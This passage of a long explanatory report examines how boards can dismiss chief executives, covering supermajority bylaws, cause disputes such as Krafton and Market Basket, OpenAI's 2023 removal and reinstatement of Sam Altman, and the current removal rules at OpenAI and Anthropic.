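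Gorman also tried to remove Gary Salamone through the board. At a telephone meeting in February 2015, Gorman and another director, Terrence Ford, proposed the removal, but the other three people voting as directors adjourned the meeting before a vote. Gorman and Ford then reconvened on another line and voted to remove him. One of the other three may already have resigned, but Noble didn't need to settle that because the board had at least four members either way, so two votes were not a majority.

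National Law Review's *Does The Power To Choose Not Include The Power To Remove?* (2015) questioned Noble's view in the ruling that section 142, which covers how a company chooses its officers, does not cover removing them. Noble himself noted that the statute expressly let stockholders elect officers until 1967, and he left open whether a bylaw could still let stockholders fill a vacant office.

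Section 122(18), which the legislature added after the BRP case, covers contracts that the company itself has agreed to. Gorman bypassed the board when he adopted his bylaw, so the section doesn't make a bylaw like his valid.

Noble advised a majority stockholder who wants a new chief executive to replace the directors. Requiring a supermajority of directors to remove a chief executive therefore gives little protection against someone who can replace the whole board at once, because the new directors can all vote for removal. It gives much more protection if the board is staggered.

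### Protections that come from mergers

When two companies merge, each may worry that the other will remove its leader after the deal is done. They can agree in advance who will be chief executive and write that agreement into the combined company's bylaws. A supermajority rule then stops one side's directors from breaking the agreement with the help of one or two directors from the other side.

Truist, the bank that BB&T and SunTrust formed under a 2019 merger agreement, named both its first chief executive and his successor in its bylaws. Kelly King of BB&T would run the bank until September 2021, and William Rogers of SunTrust would then take over. The bylaws put special restrictions on removing either man until the third anniversary of the merger. They also covered a failure to appoint Rogers as planned, since the board could otherwise have denied him the job without dismissing anyone.

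Morgan Stanley's rule protecting the chief executive had no end date, and in 2005 directors still needed three-quarters of the entire board to amend it. The board needed the same vote to change the other three-quarters requirements in the bylaws until December 31, 2000, and a simple majority after that. Stockholders could amend the bylaws only with 80% of the voting stock.

The bank also had a staggered board. Four directors' terms ended in 2006, four in 2007 and five in 2008. An investor who won every election from 2006 would have had eight of the thirteen seats after the 2007 meeting, enough for an ordinary majority. The investor would not have had the ten votes needed to remove the chief executive until after the 2008 meeting.

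By then, a group of former employees was running a media campaign, begun in March 2005, to have Purcell removed. On May 1, Morgan Stanley (2005) announced that its directors unanimously supported management. The directors also dropped the three-quarters rule, so that a simple majority could remove the chief executive, and decided that from 2006 every director would stand for election each year. Under the old bylaws, dropping the rule needed the votes of at least ten directors, as many as removing Purcell would have.

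Purcell resigned later that year. According to The Independent, he called the attacks on him unjustified but saw no sign that they would stop. He left with about $62.3 million in shares, pension and retirement benefits.

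## Who can review a removal, and what can a review undo?

A dismissed executive can seek review of the board's decision, but usually only after leaving office, and can usually win no more than money. The five common forms of review are a hearing before the board, arbitration, a lawsuit over the contract, a Delaware lawsuit over who holds the office, and an investigation by an outside law firm. An executive can win one of these and lose another on the same facts, because each form of review addresses a different question.

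### The forms of review

A hearing takes place before the dismissal and can prevent it. The executive can usually bring a lawyer, but the people who brought the charges often decide the outcome. Directors generally owe an executive a hearing only if a contract or the company's own rules require one. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* describes an April 2026 ruling under which a Delaware board can remove a chief executive without giving advance notice of its plan.

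Many executive contracts send disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the two sides choose. Arbitration is usually confidential, and a court can overturn the result only on narrow grounds such as corruption, not because the arbitrator got the facts wrong. If a safety lead's contract has an arbitration clause, the public might never learn why the company dismissed her. An executive whose contract has no such clause can sue in court for breach of contract. In both cases, the dispute is usually about whether the company owes severance.

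Section 225 of the Delaware Code lets a stockholder, a director or an officer whose position is in dispute ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a removal was valid and who holds the office. The court can also consider whether fraud, deceit or a breach of contract tainted the removal, according to Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Section 225 Dispute and Declines to Invalidate Written Consents*. If the removal was invalid, the executive is still in office. But if the only defect was procedural, the directors can hold a proper meeting and dismiss the executive again.

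The April 2026 ruling came from a section 225 case about Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, owned about 28% of the company, and his three sisters together held a majority. Over about five years, the sisters replaced his allies on the board with outside directors. On September 9, 2025, the three remaining directors dismissed him without cause, then asked the court to confirm that the dismissal was valid.

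Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, asked whether the directors who dismissed Demoulas had used their powers correctly and acted in good faith. The bylaws allowed dismissal without cause, and by the trial nobody disputed the vote. Demoulas argued that the directors were serving his sisters rather than the company. He proved that he was good at running the business and that its performance was not the reason for his dismissal. He still lost because the directors could rationally believe that his resistance to oversight threatened the company.

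Demoulas had regained his job as chief executive outside court after an earlier board dismissed him in June 2014. Employees walked out and customers boycotted the stores for weeks, and the relatives behind that dismissal then agreed to sell their shares for $1.6 billion.

A board can also hire an outside law firm to investigate before or after it decides. OpenAI's board hired WilmerHale after Sam Altman's dismissal. Market Basket's board suspended Demoulas in the spring of 2025 and hired Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. The firm's report concluded that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, a plan for another walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. The board dismissed him a week later.

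Demoulas never disputed the report's conclusions, but Quinn Emanuel also represented the directors in the lawsuit that followed. A firm that may become the board's advocate is not a neutral judge of the board. An investigator also cannot reinstate anyone. The report only gives the directors, and perhaps later a court, a reason to act.

### The standard of review

The standard of review determines how much a court or arbitrator defers to the board. Delaware courts judge most board decisions, including an ordinary dismissal, by the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the executive disproves one of these, the court asks only whether the decision was rational. Laster quotes a description of this review from an earlier opinion: "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates".

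To overcome the rule, Demoulas had to show that at least two of the three directors were careless, lacked independence or acted in bad faith. If he had shown this, the directors would have had to prove that their decision was entirely fair. They had not tried to prove that, so he would have won.

A claim for severance is different because the contract defines cause. If the contract has no rule on who decides whether cause exists, a court normally decides for itself, and the company has to prove cause. A clause requiring de novo review puts this in writing, which is especially useful if an arbitrator might otherwise defer to the board. Some contracts instead make the board's good-faith finding conclusive, so the executive has to prove bad faith.

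Suppose a company dismisses its safety lead for leaking confidential test results, which would be cause under her contract. The evidence suggests a 40% chance that she did it. Her severance would be $3.15 million.

| Clause on cause | What the reviewer decides | If the directors honestly believe she did it | If the leak is a pretext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule on who decides | Whether she leaked the results | She gets $3.15 million | She gets $3.15 million |
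| De novo review | Whether she leaked the results | She gets $3.15 million | She gets $3.15 million |
| Good-faith finding is conclusive | Whether the directors honestly believed it | She gets nothing | She gets $3.15 million if she can prove the pretext |

She wins under the first two clauses because the company has to show that a leak is more likely than not. A conclusive clause therefore hurts her most when the board makes an honest mistake. It also makes a pretext harder to expose, because most of the evidence of what directors really thought is in their own messages.

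### Two disputes over cause

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The sale agreement let the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, keep control of the studio, including when to launch games. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

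By 2025 a sequel looked likely to trigger the extra payment. Krafton's chief executive consulted ChatGPT about how to take over the studio, and the company locked the studio out of its own publishing platform. On July 1 it dismissed all three men on the sole ground that they intended to release the game too early.

Krafton had dropped that ground by the trial. It argued instead that the founders had concealed their withdrawal from making games and that all three men had downloaded company data. McGuire alone had taken 99,902 files. The parties disputed only one part of the definition of cause, an intentional act of dishonesty. Krafton claimed that any deliberate act was enough, whatever its purpose.

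In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) held that Krafton had no cause for the removals. Krafton had to prove an intent to deceive, and it could not, because its own managers had known about the founders' reduced roles and even encouraged Cleveland's film projects. Will called the downloads wrong, but found that the men had feared a lockout, kept the files confidential and returned them.

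The definition gave no special weight to Krafton's own opinion, so the judge decided for herself whether it was met. A clause making Krafton's opinion conclusive would probably not have helped the company, because she found that its new reasons were pretexts. She cited *A&J Capital v. Law Office of Krug* (2019) as authority for holding a company to its definition. In that case, the party defending a removal had to show conduct that met the agreement's standard.

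Krafton relied on *Metro Storage v. Harron* (2022), which the employer had won. Its executive had disclosed confidential information to a client that was also a competitor, and later joined that client. The court accepted that the employer would have dismissed him for cause if it had known about his outside consulting. Vice Chancellor Will pointed out that Krafton had no evidence that Gill or the founders planned to compete with it.

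### Getting the job back

Courts usually award money for a wrongful dismissal. They are reluctant to make a company reinstate an executive it no longer trusts, partly because a judge cannot easily supervise the relationship afterwards. A severance clause makes reinstatement even less likely, because the two sides have already agreed on compensation for a dismissal.

Vice Chancellor Will nevertheless reinstated Gill as chief executive. The sale agreement promised the three men control of the studio and allowed specific performance, a court order to do what a contract requires rather than pay for breaching it. It also stated that money would not be an adequate remedy. Will held that Delaware courts respect such terms unless there is a persuasive reason not to, and that bad feeling between Gill and Krafton was not such a reason.

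She also barred Krafton from using the studio's board to obstruct Gill's decision on when to release the game. But she did not reinstate the founders, because returning Gill alone was enough to restore the control the agreement promised. None of the three men regained his board seat, since Krafton owned all the stock and could choose the directors.

Few executives have this kind of protection. Gill's came from the sale of a company, while his employment contract made him an at-will employee. A safety lead who joins a developer isn't selling it a company, but could ask for similar terms with enough bargaining power. Some whistleblower laws also allow reinstatement.

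### Misconduct discovered after a dismissal

A company that knows of a ground for dismissal but doesn't rely on it at the time generally cannot use it later. Krafton knew about the founders' reduced roles weeks before it dismissed them, so it had given up that argument. If a company discovers misconduct only after the dismissal, it must show that the conduct met the contract's definition of cause and that it would have dismissed the executive for that alone. Vice Chancellor Will did not believe that Krafton would have dismissed the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup.

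These rules matter because a company facing a large payment has a reason to search an executive's past for an excuse not to pay. In *Robinson v. Kelly Cable* (2025), an employer that had dismissed someone without cause tried years later to avoid paying severance. The court refused to let it use evidence discovered after the dismissal.

McDonald's recovered severance it had already granted. In November 2019 it dismissed its chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee. It treated the dismissal as without cause, so he kept benefits worth about $40 million at the time, mostly in shares. After a tip in July 2020, the company searched its email servers and said that it had found evidence of sexual relationships with three other employees and that he had approved a large share grant to one of them.

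McDonald's sued Steve Easterbrook, its former chief executive, in August 2020, alleging that he had lied to its investigators. He settled in December 2021 by returning shares and cash that the company valued at more than $105 million. This was more than his severance was worth when he left, partly because the share price had risen. No court decided whether McDonald's had cause to fire him in 2019, so the case is better evidence of the risk of a hurried investigation. The original investigators had not searched the servers where the company later found the evidence against him.

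### What a review can do for a safety lead

Suppose the safety lead who refused to approve a model by Friday is dismissed, sues, and a year later wins her $3.15 million. By then the public may have been using the model for a year, and the payment does not reduce the risk she was worried about.

Even fast litigation is slow compared with a release. The Krafton case was expedited, yet Gill was out of office for 258 days. The Market Basket decision came 223 days after Demoulas's dismissal. Krafton was also holding the game back, so the court could still return to Gill the decision about when to release it. A safety lead would lack that advantage, because a developer that dismisses its safety lead in order to release a model can release it the next day. If the developer publishes the weights, no court can get them all back.

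| Form of review | Could it act before the release? |
| --- | --- |
| Hearing before the board | Yes, if the dismissal cannot take effect until the hearing |
| Outside investigation | Only if the company delays the release until the investigators report |
| Arbitration | Rarely, though some arbitration rules allow a temporary order within days |
| Lawsuit over the contract | Rarely, and only with a temporary court order |
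| Section 225 action | Unlikely, and only if she is an officer or a director |

To get a temporary order, she would normally have to show that she faced harm that money could not repair, which is difficult if her contract promises her only money. Her case would be stronger if the contract gave her the power to approve releases and allowed specific performance, as Gill's agreement did for launches. Even then, she would have to reach a judge or arbitrator before the company released the model.

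A hearing before the board is more promising because directors can stop the model's release as well as the dismissal. This would help only if the company's rules kept the model on hold until the directors had heard from the safety lead. Otherwise, the chief executive could release it before the meeting.

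## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and agreed to rehire him the following Tuesday. He got his job back without a hearing, an arbitration or a lawsuit. The company's rules allowed the board to dismiss him and gave him no right to return.

### The board and its rules

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board governed both, and investors could not vote for its directors. Altman presented this arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

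By November the board had six members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Three were co-founders: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three independent directors decided to dismiss Altman.

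OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes its bylaws from January 2016. The bylaws let the board remove any officer "with or without cause", subject to any rights in the officer's employment contract. They kept Delaware's default voting rule, which requires a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. OpenAI may have amended these bylaws before 2023, but nobody has pointed to a stricter rule.

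If all six directors attended a meeting, four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, and his opponents had exactly four. A two-thirds rule, like the one OpenAI adopted in October 2025, would also have required four. A three-quarters rule would have required five, so Altman and Brockman could have blocked the dismissal together.

The bylaws also required 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, and the board could act without a meeting only if every director consented. But the directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of the members could remove a director without notice by signing a document. The other four directors could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board by signing one document. As the only directors left, they could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by signing another.

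On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered their work and that they had lost confidence in him. Fortune (2023) reported that an internal message to staff attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in communications, not "malfeasance". Under a contract like Michael Ovitz's at Disney, such a message would have made it very hard for the company to refuse severance. The message did not affect the board's power to dismiss Altman, because the directors did not need cause.

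### Five days in November

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay as an employee, but he quit that day.

Over the next few days, OpenAI's executives turned against the directors. At one meeting, Murati and others gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and threatened that the executive team would quit if they did neither, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of press reports from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Murati tried to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.

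Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday, November 20, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

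Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The number of signatures therefore can't show how many employees thought Altman was the right leader, how many wanted to protect their savings, and how many didn't want to be the last ones left.

On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman did not return to the board until March 2024.

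### Why the board gave in

Sutskever was the only person pressing for Altman's return who had a vote, and the three independent directors could outvote him. They could have kept Altman out, but might then have been in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible. Staff who quit usually lose their colleagues, equipment and some income, but these employees could have kept working together at a company that already ran OpenAI's computers. Fortune (2023) described OpenAI as "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. It argued that relying on one company for so much money and computing power had in effect given Microsoft control, although no governing document did.

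Investors also pressed for Altman's return, but the order of events suggests that pressure from staff mattered more. The board resisted a weekend of pressure from investors and executives, and appointed Shear. It agreed to Altman's return a day after almost the whole company threatened to leave.

In an October 2025 deposition, partly reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever described a proposal made that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He opposed it but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks were very brief, and he believed they ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have given the board a new management team, but staff might not have been willing to work under it.

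Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. A nonprofit board might reasonably prefer losing the company to letting it develop dangerous technology, and a board willing to lose the company would have been much harder to pressure.

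None of these pressures was a legal protection against removal. The board could still remove Altman without cause by majority vote, and nobody had the right to review its decision. His protection came from other people's willingness to leave, which made it closer to that of Arthur T. Demoulas at Market Basket in 2014, when employees and customers forced his return.

Directors have to guess how employees will react to a removal, whereas they can read a bylaw before they vote. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way. The protection an executive gets from employee support also depends little on whether the board is right. Most employees had not seen the evidence against Altman when they signed the letter, and the directors were reluctant to explain their decision.

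Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told Guest and Meaker, speaking of Altman, that the board "couldn't fire him, and that was bad". The board had the legal power to fire Altman and used it, but Ord is right that the safeguard Altman had described in June failed in practice, whether or not the board had good reasons.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee a review of the dismissal. They interviewed several leading law firms before choosing two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to Taylor's update to the announcement of Altman's return (OpenAI, 2023). The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and examined more than 30,000 documents.

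OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings on March 8, 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. The directors believed that removing him would reduce management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. They acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

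WilmerHale concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible because a board that can dismiss an executive without cause may do so even when it doesn't have to. Neither finding shows whether the dismissal was a good decision. The committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's return, and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman.

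The firm also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. This supports the directors' sincerity but does not establish that Altman had misled them. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

Critics objected that OpenAI released only a summary of the report. Outsiders cannot tell which complaints WilmerHale investigated or which it found to be true. The reviewers, Taylor and Summers, also invited suspicion because they owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

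According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But some of the board's complaints about Altman's honesty involved safety procedures, and a board can object to being misinformed about those even if it thinks the product is safe. DeepLearning.AI reports that Altman said a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

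### What witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 over the company's shift from a nonprofit to a profit-making business. Musk's lawyers used the dismissal as evidence about Altman's honesty, though it was not the basis of the claims. Several participants therefore had to testify about it.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several others left the board in quick succession. Until then, a friendly majority on the board had protected Altman from removal better than any bylaw did.

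Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it to the directors in a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

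Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also relied on her for several claims about events involving other people, and he did not check them with those people. For example, he wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator, Altman's previous employer, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested that the directors speak to certain employees, but Sutskever did not know whether they had.

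Sutskever called the process "rushed", blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not withdraw the accusations, and his remarks don't show that they were false. But they do mean that much of the written case against Altman depended on one person, who within days was demanding Altman's return.

In testimony recorded for the trial, Murati stood by her criticism, saying that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Jurors also watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley. One former director who had voted for the dismissal described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

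Altman denied the central accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* also reports that he said he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer questioned him about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board and having Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, approve the new one. If the lawyer was right about Nadella, Microsoft had influence over who would supervise Altman next, even though it had no vote.

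Some witnesses testified that the directors had followed bad advice from the board's lawyers. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely explanation. The evidence about the memo fits their view, because the directors did not need a lawyer to tell them to interview the people the memo named or to consider what the staff would do.

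### The verdict of May 2026

Musk asked for $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Although he had no vote at OpenAI, he was asking a court to do what the board failed to do in 2023.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

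The verdict left Altman in office but did not decide whether he had been honest with the board or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The deadlines Musk missed depended on harm before various dates in 2021 and 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), so the outcome was based on events more than a year before the dismissal. Musk had also accused Microsoft of helping engineer what he called a "coup" in 2023. The jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

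Musk said he would appeal. He would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late before he could get a ruling on his main claims.

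## Who can remove the chief executives of the leading AI developers now?

OpenAI's board can dismiss Sam Altman if two-thirds of its non-employee directors agree. Anthropic's directors can dismiss Dario Amodei, and an independent trust elects most of them. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, only the holders of one class of shares can dismiss Elon Musk, and he owns nearly all of that class. Meta's board can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he has enough votes to replace the board.

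### OpenAI's two-thirds rule

In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The new company's bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. The rule attracted attention in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, had described it in a written analysis. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of that analysis, reports that the previous rule required only a simple majority of the nonprofit's board.

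Schizer was a witness for Musk, who had an interest in showing that Altman had become harder to remove. But the two-thirds figure is probably right, because OpenAI could easily have exposed a misquoted bylaw. The claim that the change made Altman harder to dismiss is more doubtful.

The old rule counted every director, including Altman, while the new one leaves out employees. If Altman is the only employee on the board, every director votes, and he votes to stay, his vote counts only under the old rule.

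| Non-employee directors | Votes needed for a majority of the whole board | Votes needed for two-thirds of non-employee directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 |

With up to seven non-employee directors, the new rule never requires more votes than a majority of the whole board, but it is stricter on some larger boards. It is also stricter when non-employee directors are absent or recuse themselves, because it seems to count every non-employee director, present or not.

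The rule, as Shopifreaks describes it, covers the vote to dismiss Altman but not the grounds for dismissing him, so the directors can presumably still do so for any lawful reason. He could challenge a dismissal in the Delaware courts in the usual ways. No court has ruled on the bylaw.

In April 2026 Musk said that he would ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive. OpenAI objected that this change to the remedy he sought raised many new issues just weeks before the trial (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). Because Musk had sued too late, the judge never had to decide whether she could or should remove a chief executive whom the board supported.

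### The 2023 dismissal under the new rule

Under the new rule, OpenAI's board could have dismissed Altman in November 2023 with two votes instead of four. Only three of the six directors did not work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Two-thirds of them would have been enough, and all three wanted to dismiss him. Altman and Greg Brockman, as employees, would not have had a vote.

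Ilya Sutskever, also an employee, would have had no vote either. In 2023 the three outside directors needed his vote for a majority, according to *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, AIPressRoom's copy of a WIRED article. He had waited until Altman had fewer friends on the board, but under the new rule the outside directors alone would have decided the timing.

A two-thirds vote of all six directors would also have required four votes, so the difference comes entirely from excluding employees. The exclusion helps the board in the 2023 case because half of the directors were employees and none of the outside directors supported Altman. With six outside directors, four would have had to agree, and three loyal to Altman could have blocked his removal.

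Pressure from staff and Microsoft brought Altman back, so an easier vote to remove him would not have kept him out. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, concludes from the episode that governance rules can restrain the profit motive only to a limited extent.

### The nonprofit above OpenAI's board

In 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman. The nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation, and those directors decide who is chief executive. This gives the nonprofit a way around the two-thirds rule.

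Suppose the corporation has six non-employee directors and three of them want to dismiss Altman. They are one vote short. If the nonprofit replaces one of the other three with someone who agrees with them, they have the four votes they need to dismiss him.

How hard it is to remove Altman depends on how many of the nonprofit's directors must agree to replace someone on the corporation's board. If a simple majority is enough, that majority can still remove him, as in 2023, but it would first have to replace directors of the corporation. If replacing them also takes two-thirds, this route is no easier. Shopifreaks' summary of Schizer's analysis gives the vote required to dismiss the chief executive, but not the vote required to replace the directors.

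The shortcut is also of little use if the same people sit on both boards. Three corporation directors who want to keep Altman will not vote at the nonprofit to replace themselves. The nonprofit is a separate check on him only if enough of its directors have no seat on the corporation's board or are willing to vote against colleagues who do.

The corporation's directors may have two other ways around the rule. Because it is in the bylaws, a simple majority of them might be able to repeal it, unless the bylaws also require a larger vote to amend them. The directors might also leave Altman his title and give his powers to someone else. Morgan Stanley's old bylaws prevented this, but it is unclear whether OpenAI's do.

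The structure could also change before OpenAI sells shares to the public. It depends in part on an agreement that OpenAI made with state attorneys general in October 2025. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has announced no such request, but companies preparing to list their shares often rewrite their governing documents, as Anthropic did.

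### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Bercea's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO*. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation with five classes of shares, as NDTV Profit reports in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
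| A | Public investors and others | General matters, at one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited list of matters |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |

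Public investors are therefore in the minority on every question. They together hold 49.9% of the votes on general matters and cannot vote on who fills most board seats.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, when it amended its charter to create the Class T shares. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to choose directors who will balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

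The trust cannot dismiss Amodei. A few weeks after Altman's dismissal and return, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)". At that time the trust elected one of five directors and was due to elect three of the five later. It now elects a majority, but the prospectus still gives it no direct power over the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit.

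The trustees can replace the chief executive only through the board. They can try to persuade the Class T directors, or remove those directors and elect others. Under Delaware's default rules, only the holders of Class T shares can remove the Class T directors without cause, so the trustees need nobody else's permission. The new directors then have to vote for the dismissal. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so four directors are enough if the company uses Delaware's default of a simple majority.

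The trustees cannot simply give orders to the directors they elect, because those directors have the same balancing duty as any director of a public benefit corporation. A director who thinks Amodei strikes that balance well is free to keep him, and arguably has to. The trustees can instead choose directors whose judgement they trust and replace them if that trust proves misplaced.

This arrangement is slower than OpenAI's was in 2023, and Anthropic's founders intended it to be more stable. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders didn't want their company to fall apart. Asked whether we could see something like Altman's dismissal at Anthropic, she said, "Yes, I think we could."

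The trust's majority may also be less secure than it sounds. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the prospectus, the blogger thezvi describes one of the Class T seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trust elects exactly four of the seven directors and cannot fully control one of those seats, it may need the vote of a director it did not choose freely.

### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. The seven are Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. The share always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues, and it carries no right to Anthropic's profits.

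The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so four of the seven are enough, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and chair, have two votes and need two more. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as all the other shares, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In effect, the other stockholders then decide. Seven founders can tie only if someone abstains, but a tie becomes more likely if one of them leaves.

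Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus that Anthropic submitted to the SEC. In the first draft, the founders had no special share and the trust held control. A later draft added the Class F share, with no expiration date.

Class F lets the founders elect all directors except the Class T directors and decide other questions that come before the stockholders. It does not let them vote on dismissing the chief executive, which is the board's decision. This protects Amodei from outside investors, because an activist fund that wanted a new chief executive could not elect a director without the founders' support. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a report by CNBC, notes that the prospectus warns investors that the structure could make it harder to remove directors through a stockholder vote.

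A different rule protects against the trust by letting the founders overrule it if the employees side with them, according to thezvi. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

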